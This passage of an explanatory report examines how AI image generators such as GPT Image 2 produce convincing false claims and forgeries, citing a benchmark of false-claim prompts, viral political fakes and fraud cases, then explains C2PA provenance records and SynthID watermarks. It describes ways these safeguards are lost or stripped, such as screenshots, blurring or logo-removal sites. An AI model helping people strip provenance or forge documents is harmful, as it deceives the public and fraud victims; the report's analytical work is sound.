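OpenAI had been more confident at a press briefing for the launch, which Franzen (2026) covered for the technology site VentureBeat in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 is here and it does multilingual text*. VentureBeat asked whether people could use the tool for deceptive political campaigns, after reports of AI videos in which invented "real Americans" praised Trump. Adele Li, OpenAI's product lead for images, said the company took election interference very seriously, and that "while other platforms and companies may not have those safeguards, ChatGPT does".

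Shroff's pictures of politicians don't disprove this, because a false scene isn't necessarily election interference. But OpenAI didn't start turning requests for scenes of election interference into cartoons until October, so the safeguards Li described in April were evidently incomplete.

### False claims in ten formats

*False Claims, Credible Images* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test and gives the rate that Shroff's article lacks. It introduced EpiReal-Bench, a set of 1,000 false claims about real people, organisations and places, with 100 claims from each of ten subjects, such as elections, health, crime and the economy. Five people checked the claims and removed any that were ambiguous or whose truth was uncertain.

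The researchers then put each claim into ten formats that people tend to trust, including newspaper pages, television news, phone alerts, official documents and documentary photographs. They gave the resulting 10,000 prompts to four commercial generators. The results below are for plain requests, made by filling in a fixed template without trying to get around the safeguards. Separately, the researchers asked each system whether the claims were true.

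| Generator | Claims it called false when asked | Prompts that produced the full claim | As social media posts | As documentary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 (OpenAI) | 100% | 77.0% | 93.9% | 23.9% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 100% | 55.8% | 68.4% | 17.5% |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 (xAI) | 58.4% | 89.4% | 94.7% | 74.6% |
| Seedream 5.0 Flash (ByteDance) | 45.9% | 73.2% | 91.9% | 23.0% |

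OpenAI's and Google's systems therefore illustrated claims that they could identify as false. A system that labelled every claim false would also have scored 100% on recognising false claims, but the researchers tested true statements too, and all four systems correctly recognised the vast majority. The other two generators often failed to recognise that a claim was false.

An AI model, GPT-5.4, scored each image from 1 to 5 for how accurately and completely it expressed the false claim, and only a 5 counted as a success. This is a strict standard for content, but it doesn't measure whether the image would fool anyone. Ye and colleagues scored visual credibility separately and did not test what people came to believe.

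The low figure for documentary photographs is surprising in a model known for its realism. Ye and colleagues think the generators have stronger safeguards against this format. The grading may explain part of it, because a photograph of a minister at a desk can't state that a government has cancelled a pension scheme the way a headline can. GPT Image 2's documentary photographs averaged 3.99 points, which suggests that many failures were pictures that conveyed part of the claim rather than refusals. But xAI's generator reached 74.6% with the same format, so a photograph can evidently get full marks.

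In the nine other formats, GPT Image 2 delivered a complete false claim an average of 83% of the time. The rate was highest for social media posts, newspaper pages (92%) and phone alerts (91%), and lower for official documents (69%) and chats (65%). The formats with the highest rates are those that depend on text and layout, which the model handles much better than its predecessors did.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had run a smaller test on an earlier Google model. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, reported that Nano Banana Pro illustrated all 30 of the false claims they tried. In three cases it added convincing details unprompted. When asked for a post by the head of the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel, it supplied her real name, which was not in the prompt. The 100% isn't directly comparable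 with the 55.8% for Nano Banana 2, because the models differ and NewsGuard did not require a perfect grade for each image.

In August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, found a similar gap between text and images. The major chatbots rejected false claims about elections, but image generators from the same companies produced fake evidence for those claims, according to AInauten's *Chatbots argue against election conspiracy theories, then willingly illustrate them*. Hendrix (2026) interviewed one of the institute's researchers that month in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*.

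### How 77% and 1% can both be right

In OpenAI's April test, about 1% of the images made from hostile prompts broke the company's rules and got past its checks. This is consistent with the 77% reported by Ye and colleagues, because they counted images that fully stated a false claim, while OpenAI counted images that violated its policies. A mock newspaper page with an untrue headline doesn't necessarily violate those policies.

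One system can produce both results. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 requests for false news pages and notices lead to images that break OpenAI's rules, for instance by giving voters the wrong polling day. The checks stop 12 of these and miss 8, so the miss rate is 0.8%. The rules permit the other 980 images, however false they are. If 770 of the images users receive state their claim in full, the success rate by Ye and colleagues' standard is 77%.

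OpenAI also used different prompts, written to provoke forbidden images, including sexual and violent ones, which EpiReal-Bench hardly covers. OpenAI's figure is therefore evidence of how well the company enforces its rules, while Ye and colleagues' figure shows how much false content people can still make under those rules and checks.

The results could still conflict on elections. OpenAI forbids election interference, and 1,000 of the 10,000 EpiReal prompts concern elections. Some of the resulting images may therefore be violations that the checks missed, but the overall 77% doesn't show how many.

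### Whether generators should refuse false claims

The simplest argument for refusing is that GPT Image 2 already identified every claim in the test as false. OpenAI could make the system check each claim before drawing anything. When Ye and colleagues tried this, it stopped many false claims, although it worked much less well with xAI's generator than with the others. They also point out that authoritative-looking evidence has become easy to produce and harder to judge. A refusal spares other people from having to judge it. Chase, the bank whose cheques and alerts Shroff had forged, also wanted AI companies to help stop such crimes "at the source".

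But people can have good reasons to ask for something untrue. A satirist may want a ridiculous front page, a film crew may need newspapers about a fictional war, and a designer testing a phone app may need an alert about a flood that hasn't happened. Teachers may want a false news page to show pupils what one looks like. Ye and colleagues excluded fictional and hypothetical scenarios from their claims, so their results don't show how many of these requests a truth check would block.

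Even a joke may deceive part of its audience. In January, before Images 2.0 came out, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on the White House's use of realistic AI-edited images, which were more ambiguous than its earlier cartoonish ones. Zach Henry, a Republican communications consultant, said that people who spend a lot of time online would instantly recognise such an image as a meme, while "your grandparents" might not because it looks real. A filter can't determine from the prompt which of these people will see the picture.

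AI systems also get facts wrong. Since February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact has been questioning ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models about claims just before publishing its own articles on them. It found 39 major errors in the first five months. For example, most of the models it asked wrongly identified an AI-generated picture of a damaged window on a Ryanair flight as real. After Full Fact published an article about a false story involving Zohran Mamdani, Grok corrected its original mistake but made a new one, that Mamdani was not mayor of New York. An image generator that relied on that answer would have refused to draw an accurate news page.

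OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used developer access instead of the normal ChatGPT app and supplied links to posts instead of the image files. Google said the Gemini models were out of date. Both objections weaken the study as a test of what ordinary users see, but breaking news would be difficult for any system. People had already confirmed that the EpiReal claims were false. GPT Image 2's knowledge ends in December 2025, according to VentureBeat, so without a web search it cannot recognise a true report of later events.

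A truth check would also do little about fraud, because ChatGPT can't use public sources to check whether an employee paid $60 for a taxi or whether a customer's parcel arrived broken. Most of Shroff's forgeries involved private claims of this kind.

For that reason, rules based on what an image could be used for seem more promising than a general ban on falsehood. Wu and colleagues recommend that companies look more closely at requests for identity cards, corporate notices, medical scans, crisis scenes and likenesses of real people, and leave clearly framed creative and educational uses alone. OpenAI's October switch to cartoons for scenes of election interference is an example. A cartoon wouldn't work for a designer who needs a realistic bank alert, but a large "specimen" mark across the alert would often be acceptable and would make casual forgery at least a little harder.

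### Fakes that reached the public

The best-documented case of 2026 shows how hard it can be to trace a fake's origin. In mid-September, a picture appearing to show Trump kissing Natalie Harp, a White House aide, on a golf course spread across social media in a clear version and a blurry one. In *REVEALED*, a Washington Post article, Nover and Waldvogel (2026) found that both versions first appeared online on the same Monday. The picture was fake, as the White House said, and one sign was that the woman's hand had six fingers.

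OpenAI's checker flagged the clear version, but Mykhailo Rohoza, the X user behind one of the first viral posts, told the Post that he had found a blurry copy and used ChatGPT only to brighten and enhance it. If that is true, OpenAI's mark comes from his edit, and another program may have generated the scene. Hany Farid, an expert on AI images at Dartmouth College, thought it more likely that the clear version came first and that someone blurred it, perhaps to remove the watermark. The BBC journalist Shayan Sardarizadeh eventually found a copy of the blurry version that Google's detector flagged, but could not determine which version was older or who posted it first.

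Rozsa, in *Trump in trouble as his obsession with lies and fakes*, reports that the fact-checking site Snopes found a watermark on the clearest version showing that someone had edited it with AI tools. That fits either account. The evidence shows that OpenAI's software processed one version of the picture, but not that ChatGPT created the kiss.

The picture also didn't need to be very good. It had an extra finger, one of the oldest signs of an AI image, yet Rohoza said his post, which he had meant as a joke, received more than 10 million views. Wu and colleagues write that in institutions, too, even a flawed picture can lead to a serious mistake if the recipient trusts the apparent sender.

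Harp also appeared in a picture of a meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, which Trump himself posted later that month. According to gen-ai.news' *Trump Shares Doctored Photo That Appears to Replace Official With Natalie Harp* (2026), experts concluded that someone had altered a real photograph by replacing an official with Harp. The report doesn't name the software, and an ordinary photo editor could have made the change.

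An image that Trump posted in August has a firmer link to OpenAI. It shows him standing between the Second World War generals George Patton and Douglas MacArthur, all three in historically inaccurate uniforms. Payne (2026), in *Fact Check*, reported that a detection tool had found a watermark pointing to OpenAI's software. The watermark identifies only the company, but GPT Image 2 probably made or edited the picture, since ChatGPT was using Images 2.0 at the time. It is doubtful whether the image was a deception, because Patton died in 1945, before Trump was born.

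A fake image may also come from another company's generator. In July, a picture that supposedly showed Senator Mitch McConnell in hospital went viral, and Snopes traced it to Google's tools, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake*.

In China, the fakes that drew attention in April were business documents. Wu and colleagues describe articles by Jiemian News and ThePaper about a poster announcing a false executive appointment and a forged statement that a company was dissolving. They do not attribute either fake to a particular generator. In their own tests, journalists at both outlets also edited the portraits, names and dates on pictures of identity documents, but this is not evidence that criminals had done the same.

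An accurate AI label does not make a false claim true, as another Chinese case shows. The authorities detained a person for six days for publishing an invented video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, even though the post correctly said that AI had generated it.

### Fraud

In most reported fraud cases, the image was a small part of a longer deception. Cryptonewz's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Is Becoming a Market Fraud Tool with Deepfakes* reports that a man in Chicago lost $69,000 to a scammer who showed him an AI-generated US Marshals badge on a video call. Despite the headline, the article doesn't say which tool made the badge. Shroff mentions scammers who posed as lawyers and used an OpenAI model to make a bar association membership card. OpenAI reported this case itself, but the model predated Images 2.0.

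OpenAI's investigations suggest that scammers mostly use its products for other purposes. In a report on scam operations, OpenAI said that most of those it had disrupted used AI within existing schemes, mainly to translate, write messages and create social media content. Bitdefender's *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks* describes a criminal network that ran romance and investment scams, impersonated the police, and used ChatGPT for fake personas, translation and promotional material. Convincing fake documents would be useful for several of these schemes. However, OpenAI can report only the accounts it has caught, and a person who forges one expense receipt looks much less suspicious than a network that runs hundreds of conversations.

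The large fraud figures cover more than AI images. The FBI's latest annual report put American losses from AI scams at nearly $1 billion, according to The Atlantic, but that total includes every kind of AI. A scheme against the Italian wealth manager Fideuram, which reportedly involved €95 million, used cloned voices and faked message threads. Entrust, an identity verification company, classified 57% of the document fraud it detected between September 2023 and August 2024 as digital forgery. That category includes forgeries made with ordinary editing software, and the period ended long before GPT Image 2 came out.

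Specialists may miss fake X-rays when they don't expect them. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Tordjman and colleagues in which 17 radiologists looked at real X-rays and ones from ChatGPT's GPT-4o generator. Before they knew the study's purpose, seven of them (41%) noticed on their own that some of the images were AI-generated. Once they knew, they correctly classified an average of 75% of the images. An insurer's medical reviewer would normally be unwarned, as the radiologists were at first.

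### Why the known cases can't show how common misuse is

A fake becomes a known case only if someone discovers it, reports it and publishes the report. The chance of this varies widely by type of fake. If companies discover 2% of 1,000 forged receipts, and fact-checkers discover all of 20 viral political fakes, the public record will contain 20 of each, although the receipts were 50 times as common. The most successful forgeries are the least likely to appear in the record, since the victim never finds out.

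Fact-checkers can trace many images to OpenAI and Google because both companies mark their output. Pictures from programs that leave no such mark stay unattributed, so the two companies' share of confirmed cases overstates their share of all cases. Simple counts of news reports can also mislead, because the database that holds reports of real harm includes Report 7174, which describes an experiment in which Shroff defrauded nobody.

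Even investigators with privileged access may be unable to measure the damage. In a report on a romance scam, OpenAI said it could read conversations that mentioned payments of thousands of dollars but couldn't see whether the victims had paid. Canada's privacy commissioner, who investigated sexualised deepfakes made with Grok, cited news estimates of about 1.8 million such images since 29 December 2025 but declined to settle on an exact number.

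A useful estimate would need a random sample. An insurer could take a few hundred claims at random, check each one thoroughly whether or not it looked suspicious, and count the fakes. This would be expensive, and the result would apply only to that insurer's claims.

### Real images called fake

Nover and Waldvogel asked Farid why a crude hoax like the golf course picture mattered. He worried about its effect on other images. "When you sow distrust of the visual record, nothing has to be real," he said. The White House was right to call that picture fake, but people who remember the hoax will have some reason to believe a politician who calls a genuine photograph fake. Researchers call the politician's advantage the liar's dividend.

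Documented examples from 2026 of real images or footage being mistaken for AI are harder to find than fakes. In the clearest one, Full Fact's study asked Gemini 3.1 Pro about video of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates. Gemini said that AI had generated it, and gave the same wrong answer after Full Fact had published its article. The footage was real but had a false caption, so the post deserved doubt, but Gemini's explanation would have led people to reject real footage of the fire.

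This is the only false dismissal among the dozens of errors that Full Fact lists. Far more often, the chatbots accepted fakes as real or gave the wrong location for real footage. False dismissals may not be rare, though, because Full Fact mostly examines claims that turn out to be false, which gives a chatbot few chances to reject a true one. The students who judged Yang and colleagues' mix of real and fake documents often dismissed real ones as fake.

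Proving that a picture is genuine takes much the same evidence as exposing a forgery. Experts could tell that someone had altered the photograph of Trump and Xi because the original showed a different person in Harp's place. A news photographer accused of faking a picture can usually produce the original file, other shots of the scene and the names of witnesses. Someone who took a single phone picture of a damaged car before it was repaired may have no other evidence of the damage.

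## Signed metadata and what happens to it when an image is shared

A person with a single genuine photograph could defend it more easily if the file contained a trustworthy record of its origin. C2PA metadata can provide such a record for both camera pictures and AI images, and ChatGPT adds it to the images it makes. The record is very hard to forge but easy to lose. Even when it is intact, a platform may not label the image. In a September 2026 test, Instagram and X labelled a ChatGPT image as AI, but TikTok did not.

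### What the record contains

C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the group behind the standard. Six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing the standard in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Engineers call the record a manifest, and its public name is Content Credentials.

A manifest has three parts: assertions, a claim and a signature (C2PA, 2025). The assertions are statements about the file, such as which program made it. The claim links these statements, and the signature seals the claim. Two assertions are required. One lists the actions taken on the file, and the other, called the hard binding, ties the manifest to that particular file.

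For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a hyperrealistic image of a person walking down the street. They made the image on 21 September, so it came from Images 2.5. A public checking tool could verify its C2PA record. The table shows what such a record contains, based on C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026).

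| Part of the record | For a picture ChatGPT made from text |
|---|---|
| First action | "Created", because there was no earlier file |
| Time | When ChatGPT made the picture |
| Software | The OpenAI tool that made it |
| Source type | "Trained algorithmic media", the standard's term for a picture made entirely by AI |
| Hard binding | A code calculated from the file |
| Signature | OpenAI's, with a certificate that identifies the signer |

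The standard also allows a company to store the prompt and any reference pictures. OpenAI says its records contain no details about the prompt or the user.

An edited photograph gets a different record. If a user uploads a picture of a car and asks ChatGPT to add a dent, the first action in the record should be "opened", with the uploaded photo listed as the parent. The record also lists the edit and marks it as made by AI. If the camera attached its own record to the photograph, the new record can include it, so that a later viewer can trace the picture's history back to the camera.

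### How software checks it

The code in the hard binding is a hash, a short string that a program calculates from the file. C2PA uses SHA-256, whose result is always 256 bits long, however large the picture. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. The chance that an altered picture has the same hash as the original is about 1 in 2^256, or 1 in 10^77.

OpenAI signs the claim with a private key, a number that only it should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which comes in a certificate. Certificate authorities issue these certificates, and C2PA publishes a list of the authorities it trusts. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check a website's identity.

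A viewer's software follows the order of checks in C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification. It finds the newest manifest and its claim, verifies the signature, examines the time-stamp and checks whether the authority has withdrawn the certificate. It then checks the manifest's statements and the records of any earlier files. Finally, it recalculates the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest.

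Suppose a forger wants to put a politician's face on the person in the street but keep OpenAI's record. Editing the picture changes its hash, so the last check fails. The forger could write the new hash into the record, but the claim includes hashes of the statements, which would no longer match. Rewriting the claim would break OpenAI's signature, and only OpenAI has the key to make a new one. If the forger signed with another key, the software would not show OpenAI as the signer. C2PA's *FAQs* therefore call forging a record infeasible with today's technology, although anyone can remove a record by taking a screenshot of the picture.

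### What a valid or missing record means

A valid record shows that a trusted signer vouched for the file and that nobody has changed it since. C2PA stresses that it doesn't judge whether the statements in a record are true. Wu and colleagues point out that even a truthful account of how someone made a file doesn't establish that the event in the picture happened. A camera that supports the standard would produce a valid record for a photo of an AI image on a screen. A chart made with ChatGPT also carries OpenAI's record, even if every figure in it is correct.

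OpenAI warns that its mark alone doesn't show whether its tools generated a picture or only edited it, or how much they changed. Someone could try to discredit an embarrassing real photograph by asking ChatGPT to brighten it, then pointing to OpenAI's mark on the result. A complete metadata record might show that the picture began as an existing image, because the first entry should be "opened" instead of "created". That entry could also have helped to test Rohoza's claim that he had used ChatGPT only to enhance an existing copy of the golf course picture.

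A missing record doesn't show whether a picture is real or fake, because a ChatGPT image may have lost its record and many cameras don't write one. The World Privacy Forum warns that missing C2PA metadata can still count against a picture. That would be unfair to a witness whose phone doesn't support the standard.

### OpenAI's use of the standard

OpenAI began adding Content Credentials to DALL·E 3 images in 2024, and later added them to images from ChatGPT's newer generators and to videos from Sora. It also joined C2PA's steering committee. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), published on 19 May, announced that the company had become a "Conforming Generator Product", meaning that C2PA has assessed how OpenAI creates its records and accepted it into a certification programme.

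To qualify, a company signs a legal agreement, supplies technical documentation, and explains how it creates and stores its signing keys and protects the product against misuse, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. C2PA then adds the product to a public list, and the company can obtain a certificate from an authority on the trust list. The certificate states one of two assurance levels, which indicate how far the product's security can be trusted. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* reported that Google's Pixel 10 phone had reached the higher level when the programme began. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a level for its tools.

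Conformance should reduce errors in the records. In *Questions Regarding OpenAI's Implementation of the C2PA Standard for Generative AI Images*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a master's student complained that ChatGPT's images lacked a compulsory field. One user's complaint is weak evidence, but a platform's software could reject a record over that kind of mistake. Conformance also gives platforms a current list of signers to trust. C2PA's checking tool still accepts certificates from an older, interim list, but other software doesn't have to.

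OpenAI argues that a record is useful only if it survives beyond the first platform, and that conformance "makes that possible". This is true, but a social network can still discard a flawless record. According to OpenAI's help page, its signals are also absent from images that developers generate with gpt-image-1 and gpt-image-1.5, two older models it plans to retire.

### How an image loses its record

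A screenshot is a new file that the phone or computer makes from the pixels on its screen, so it has none of the original metadata. Converting a picture from PNG to JPEG also creates a new file, and a program that doesn't support C2PA will usually leave the record out.

Uploading an image is the most common way to lose its signed metadata accidentally. Social networks make smaller, compressed copies of each picture to suit different screens. They can't copy the old record into the new file, because the hash would no longer match. To keep the history intact, a platform would have to write a new record that lists the resizing and names the original as the parent, then sign it. C2PA acknowledges that platforms routinely drop or damage records because they don't do this.

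C2PA also offers a way to recover a lost record. A company can keep a copy in an online store and find it using either an invisible watermark or a fingerprint, which software calculates from the picture's content. Unlike a hash, a fingerprint stays similar when the picture changes slightly. This means it can also match the wrong picture, so C2PA recommends that a person check the result. OpenAI adds Google's SynthID watermark to its images as a second signal. The watermark can survive some changes to the image but contains much less information than the record.

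A platform may read the record, show a label and keep the record, or do only some of these. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts from four platforms, most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checkers could still detect. Only TikTok consistently wrote a record of its own AI labels into the downloaded files. An image moved from one network to another has therefore usually lost the record of its origin, even if the first network labelled it correctly.

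### Which platforms show a label

Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, reviewed the policies of 40 platforms. Nine said they looked for signals embedded in AI content: Behance, DeviantArt, Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Meta named OpenAI among the companies whose images it intended to label.

Several audits have tested these promises by posting AI content and counting the labels. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, made 516 posts of AI images and videos over three weeks for its first audit, in October 2025. It posted them on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, which correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools.

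The Washington Post ran a smaller test that month, posting one Sora video with its record intact to eight platforms. All eight removed the record, and only YouTube disclosed that the clip wasn't real. Viewers had to click into the video's description to see the notice, which called the clip "altered or synthetic content" without mentioning AI.

Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues used an empty account to post 17 files from ten AI tools to four platforms, and looked for labels after 24 hours. They found labels on 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%.

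| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) | ChatGPT image labelled in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |
| YouTube | About 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) | Not tested (videos only) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) | No |
| Instagram | 14% | 14 of 17 (82%) | Yes |
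| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) | Yes |

OpenAI's content did better than these averages in March. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled all of it, according to the IPTC, the press industry body that maintains an older metadata standard for photographs. Many of the other failures came from companies using different formats. Meta recorded the use of AI in an IPTC field that LinkedIn didn't appear to read, and Instagram seemed to read that field but not C2PA records. Pinterest read both, but could interpret only OpenAI's simple C2PA records, not Google's more complicated ones. Indicator found that the upload device could also affect whether a label appeared.

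The September average includes files that carried no C2PA record. The public tool could verify a record in 11 of the 17 files, and by a count from the published results, the platforms labelled 28 of the 38 uploads of those files, or 74%. Instagram labelled all 11, TikTok and X labelled 7 each, and YouTube labelled 3 of the 5 videos. TikTok did not label the ChatGPT image, which is odd because TikTok says in its policy that it uses C2PA metadata. The test included only one ChatGPT image, so we can't tell whether this was a consistent problem or a glitch.

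Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% suggests that the platform now reads more kinds of signal. The two audits used different tools and the second was small, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. YouTube labelled all of OpenAI's content in March but missed the one OpenAI video in September, though a single upload is weak evidence of how reliably it applies labels.

Some labels are also easy to overlook. In a separate collection of 10,722 public posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 60% of the AI labels on Instagram and 82% of those on YouTube were directly visible. Viewers had to open the post's description to see the rest.

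The researchers also looked for deepfakes in 500 of these posts. In posts they had found with search words such as "war", "flood" and "trump", they identified 43 deepfakes. The platforms had labelled 14 of them, again 33%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

These posts are closer to what users see, but they are a less direct test of the platforms. Some of the deepfakes may have come from generators that add no record, or from people who removed it, leaving the platform nothing to read. The researchers also counted only pictures and videos with clear signs of manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

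### The argument over visible marks

When the GPT-4o generator came out in March 2025, BGR's *ChatGPT's New Image Generation Is Unreal* complained that its images had no visible watermark, so most people wouldn't be able to tell them from real photos. OpenAI marked the images in their metadata, which the article called "useless".

The complaint also applies to Images 2.0, since OpenAI's April safety report lists no visible mark. In August, OpenAI told users they could ask for a visible watermark in their prompt, which an honest user might do but a forger won't. The street picture that Rijsbosch and colleagues made with Images 2.5 had no visible mark either.

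For an ordinary viewer, "useless" is nearly right unless the platform shows a label, because the record has probably gone by the time they save the picture to check it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind C2PA, acknowledged to Indicator in 2025 that "display on platforms is inconsistent". He said some platforms read the records for internal purposes without showing users the result, and he expected more platforms to start displaying it.

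Farid told Indicator that AI disclosure was not the platforms' highest priority. Brendan Quinn, the IPTC's managing director, said the platforms had the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" but needed the will. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, concluded from the March audit that nobody could take the companies' voluntary commitments seriously.

The record is more useful to people who can ask for the original file. A picture editor who receives a photograph by email can ask the sender for the unedited version. If that file has an OpenAI record, the editor knows to ask what ChatGPT did to the picture. A careful forger would remove the record first, but a careless one, or someone passing on a picture in good faith, might not.

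Newsrooms may gain more from using C2PA for their own photographs. Kodera (小寺, 2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, a report on disinformation in Ukraine, describes a shift in the standard's role from exposing fakes to authenticating real footage. In October 2026, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced that the British government is trying something similar with its own material. Removal is less of a threat here because honest photographers have good reason to keep the metadata.

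Visible marks also have problems. The Washington Post reported that websites for removing the logo on every Sora clip appeared soon after OpenAI released the app. A small mark can also go unnoticed. Rijsbosch and colleagues found 31 posts with an AI notice in the picture or video itself, but in 14 of them the notice was only a small Gemini symbol in the corner. A mark large enough to be obvious would spoil a birthday card or a restaurant menu, where nobody is being deceived.

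Labels can also mislead people. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, note that an AI label shows how an image was made but not why. A charity's honest illustration and a fraudster's fake photograph would carry the same label. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite user studies in which labels helped people recognise AI content, but also some in which labels reduced belief in true claims or made unlabelled fakes more believable. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, designed an experiment to test for that last effect. If it is real, labelling only images from cooperating companies could make fakes from other sources more convincing.

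Hidden records have a different drawback: people may not know what they are sharing. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, passes on a warning from the human rights group WITNESS, which gives the example of a film-maker who wants to leak footage anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name and email address when she installed it, so the records could reveal who she is. C2PA replies that its core standard doesn't attribute content to individuals, although some groups are developing extensions that do. OpenAI's records leave out the user, so they shouldn't create this risk.

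A label that the platform displays next to the picture doesn't damage the design, and it can link to details such as whether AI made the whole image or only edited it. Rijsbosch and colleagues recommend that platforms show every AI label directly with the content and keep the hidden signals after upload.

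## The invisible watermark, the public checker and the law

A screenshot loses an image's signed metadata, so OpenAI also hides a mark in the pixels using SynthID, a system from Google DeepMind. In Google's own tests, software found such marks in 99.98% of pictures after ordinary changes such as compression and cropping. OpenAI's public checker looks only for OpenAI's marks, so it can give good evidence that a picture passed through the company's tools, but very little that a picture is real.

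### How the watermark works

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns a copy with slightly different pixels, which carry a hidden pattern. The decoder calculates a score for how likely a picture is to contain that pattern, without needing the original. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, it can mark those from any company's model.

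During training, the encoder marks a picture, a program alters the marked and unmarked versions at random, for instance by cropping them, and the decoder tries to tell which is which. In slightly simplified form, training looks for the encoder *f* and the decoder *g* that minimise the average of

error(*g*(*t*(*f*(*x*))), "marked") + error(*g*(*t*(*x*)), "unmarked")

while the visible difference between *x* and *f*(*x*) stays below a fixed limit.

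Here *x* is the picture and *t* is the random alteration. The first term grows when the decoder misses a mark, and the second grows when it finds one that isn't there. A looser limit would allow a stronger pattern that survives more damage, but people might notice it. Google found automatic measures of visibility unreliable and relied mainly on human raters. They looked for flaws in pictures with and without the mark, and the team considered the mark invisible if flaws weren't significantly more common in the marked pictures.

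The decoder reports a mark if the score is above a threshold, which trades missed marks against false alarms, as it does in detectors that judge appearance. Google's method for setting the threshold is to compare each new picture with *n* pictures known to have no mark:

*p* = (1 + number of unmarked pictures that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

Suppose Google has 9,999 unmarked pictures and only 4 of them score at least as high as the new one. Then *p* is 5/10,000, or 0.05%. If Google accepts a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the decoder reports a mark. If 30 pictures scored that high, *p* would be 0.31% and the decoder would not report one. A second comparison, with marked pictures, shows whether the score is unusually low for a picture with the mark. If neither comparison is clear, the system can decline to answer.

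The mark can also contain a short message. The version that Google offers to other companies fits 136 bits into a picture of 512 × 512 pixels, and Google uses them to tell its customers' images apart. After random alterations, the decoder read an average of 99.59% of the bits correctly. If the errors were spread evenly, only about 57% of pictures would return the whole message intact (0.9959^136). The true share should be higher because the errors probably cluster in the most damaged pictures, but identifying the customer is still harder than detecting the mark.

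### What Google measured

Gowal and colleagues tested this external version on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of everyday alteration, including rotation, noise, filters and added text. They set the threshold so that the decoder flagged 0.1% of unmarked pictures, averaged over the strongest alterations.

| Pictures | Marks found by SynthID | Marks found by the best of seven rivals |
|---|---|---|
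| Unaltered | 100% | 100% |
| Altered at random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| Altered at the strongest setting | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Several alterations combined, at the strongest setting | 98.06% | 55.96% |

These results are far better than those of any program that judges appearance has achieved on GPT Image 2, because the decoder looks for a pattern that its developers put there. A false alarm rate of 0.1% could still be too high for a social network, which would wrongly flag a million photographs for every billion unmarked ones it checked.

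Google chose the tests for its own product, and results from photographs are weak evidence of how well it marks text-rich images. Gowal and colleagues write that logos, slow colour gradients and nearly uniform pictures are difficult to mark invisibly, and that a company may decide to leave some of them unmarked. A receipt or a bank notice is mostly plain background, so its mark may well be weaker than a street scene's. Gowal and colleagues also don't identify which version of the watermark OpenAI uses. OpenAI has published no error rates for its checker, and on an earlier help page it said only that errors "can happen, but they are rare".

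The tests covered ordinary changes, but people can also remove or imitate watermarks deliberately, and Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible.

### What OpenAI added, and when

OpenAI had promised an invisible watermark for DALL·E 3 but hadn't released it by October 2025, according to Gowal and colleagues. With Images 2.0 on 21 April 2026, OpenAI announced a watermark that was "imperceptible, robust, and content-specific", along with internal tools to help assess whether an image came from its products. It didn't name the watermark or give the public a way to check for it.

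On 19 May, OpenAI announced that it was adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its developer service (the API) and its programming assistant, Codex. It opened a preview of the public checker the same day. On 31 July, it extended SynthID and the checker to audio and let developers run checks from their own software. The September safety report for Images 2.5 lists SynthID for all three image sources.

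OpenAI hasn't made clear whether the April watermark was already SynthID. The word "content-specific" would fit, because SynthID's pattern depends on the picture, but the May announcement presented SynthID as an addition. So it's unclear whether the public checker can read the watermark in images made between 21 April and 19 May. The checker should still recognise an original file from those four weeks by its signed metadata, but it might find nothing in a screenshot of the image. OpenAI lists images made "before provenance signals were available" as a possible reason for an empty result, without giving a cut-off date. Lila Shroff made her fake prescriptions and passports in that period.

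### Three files in the checker

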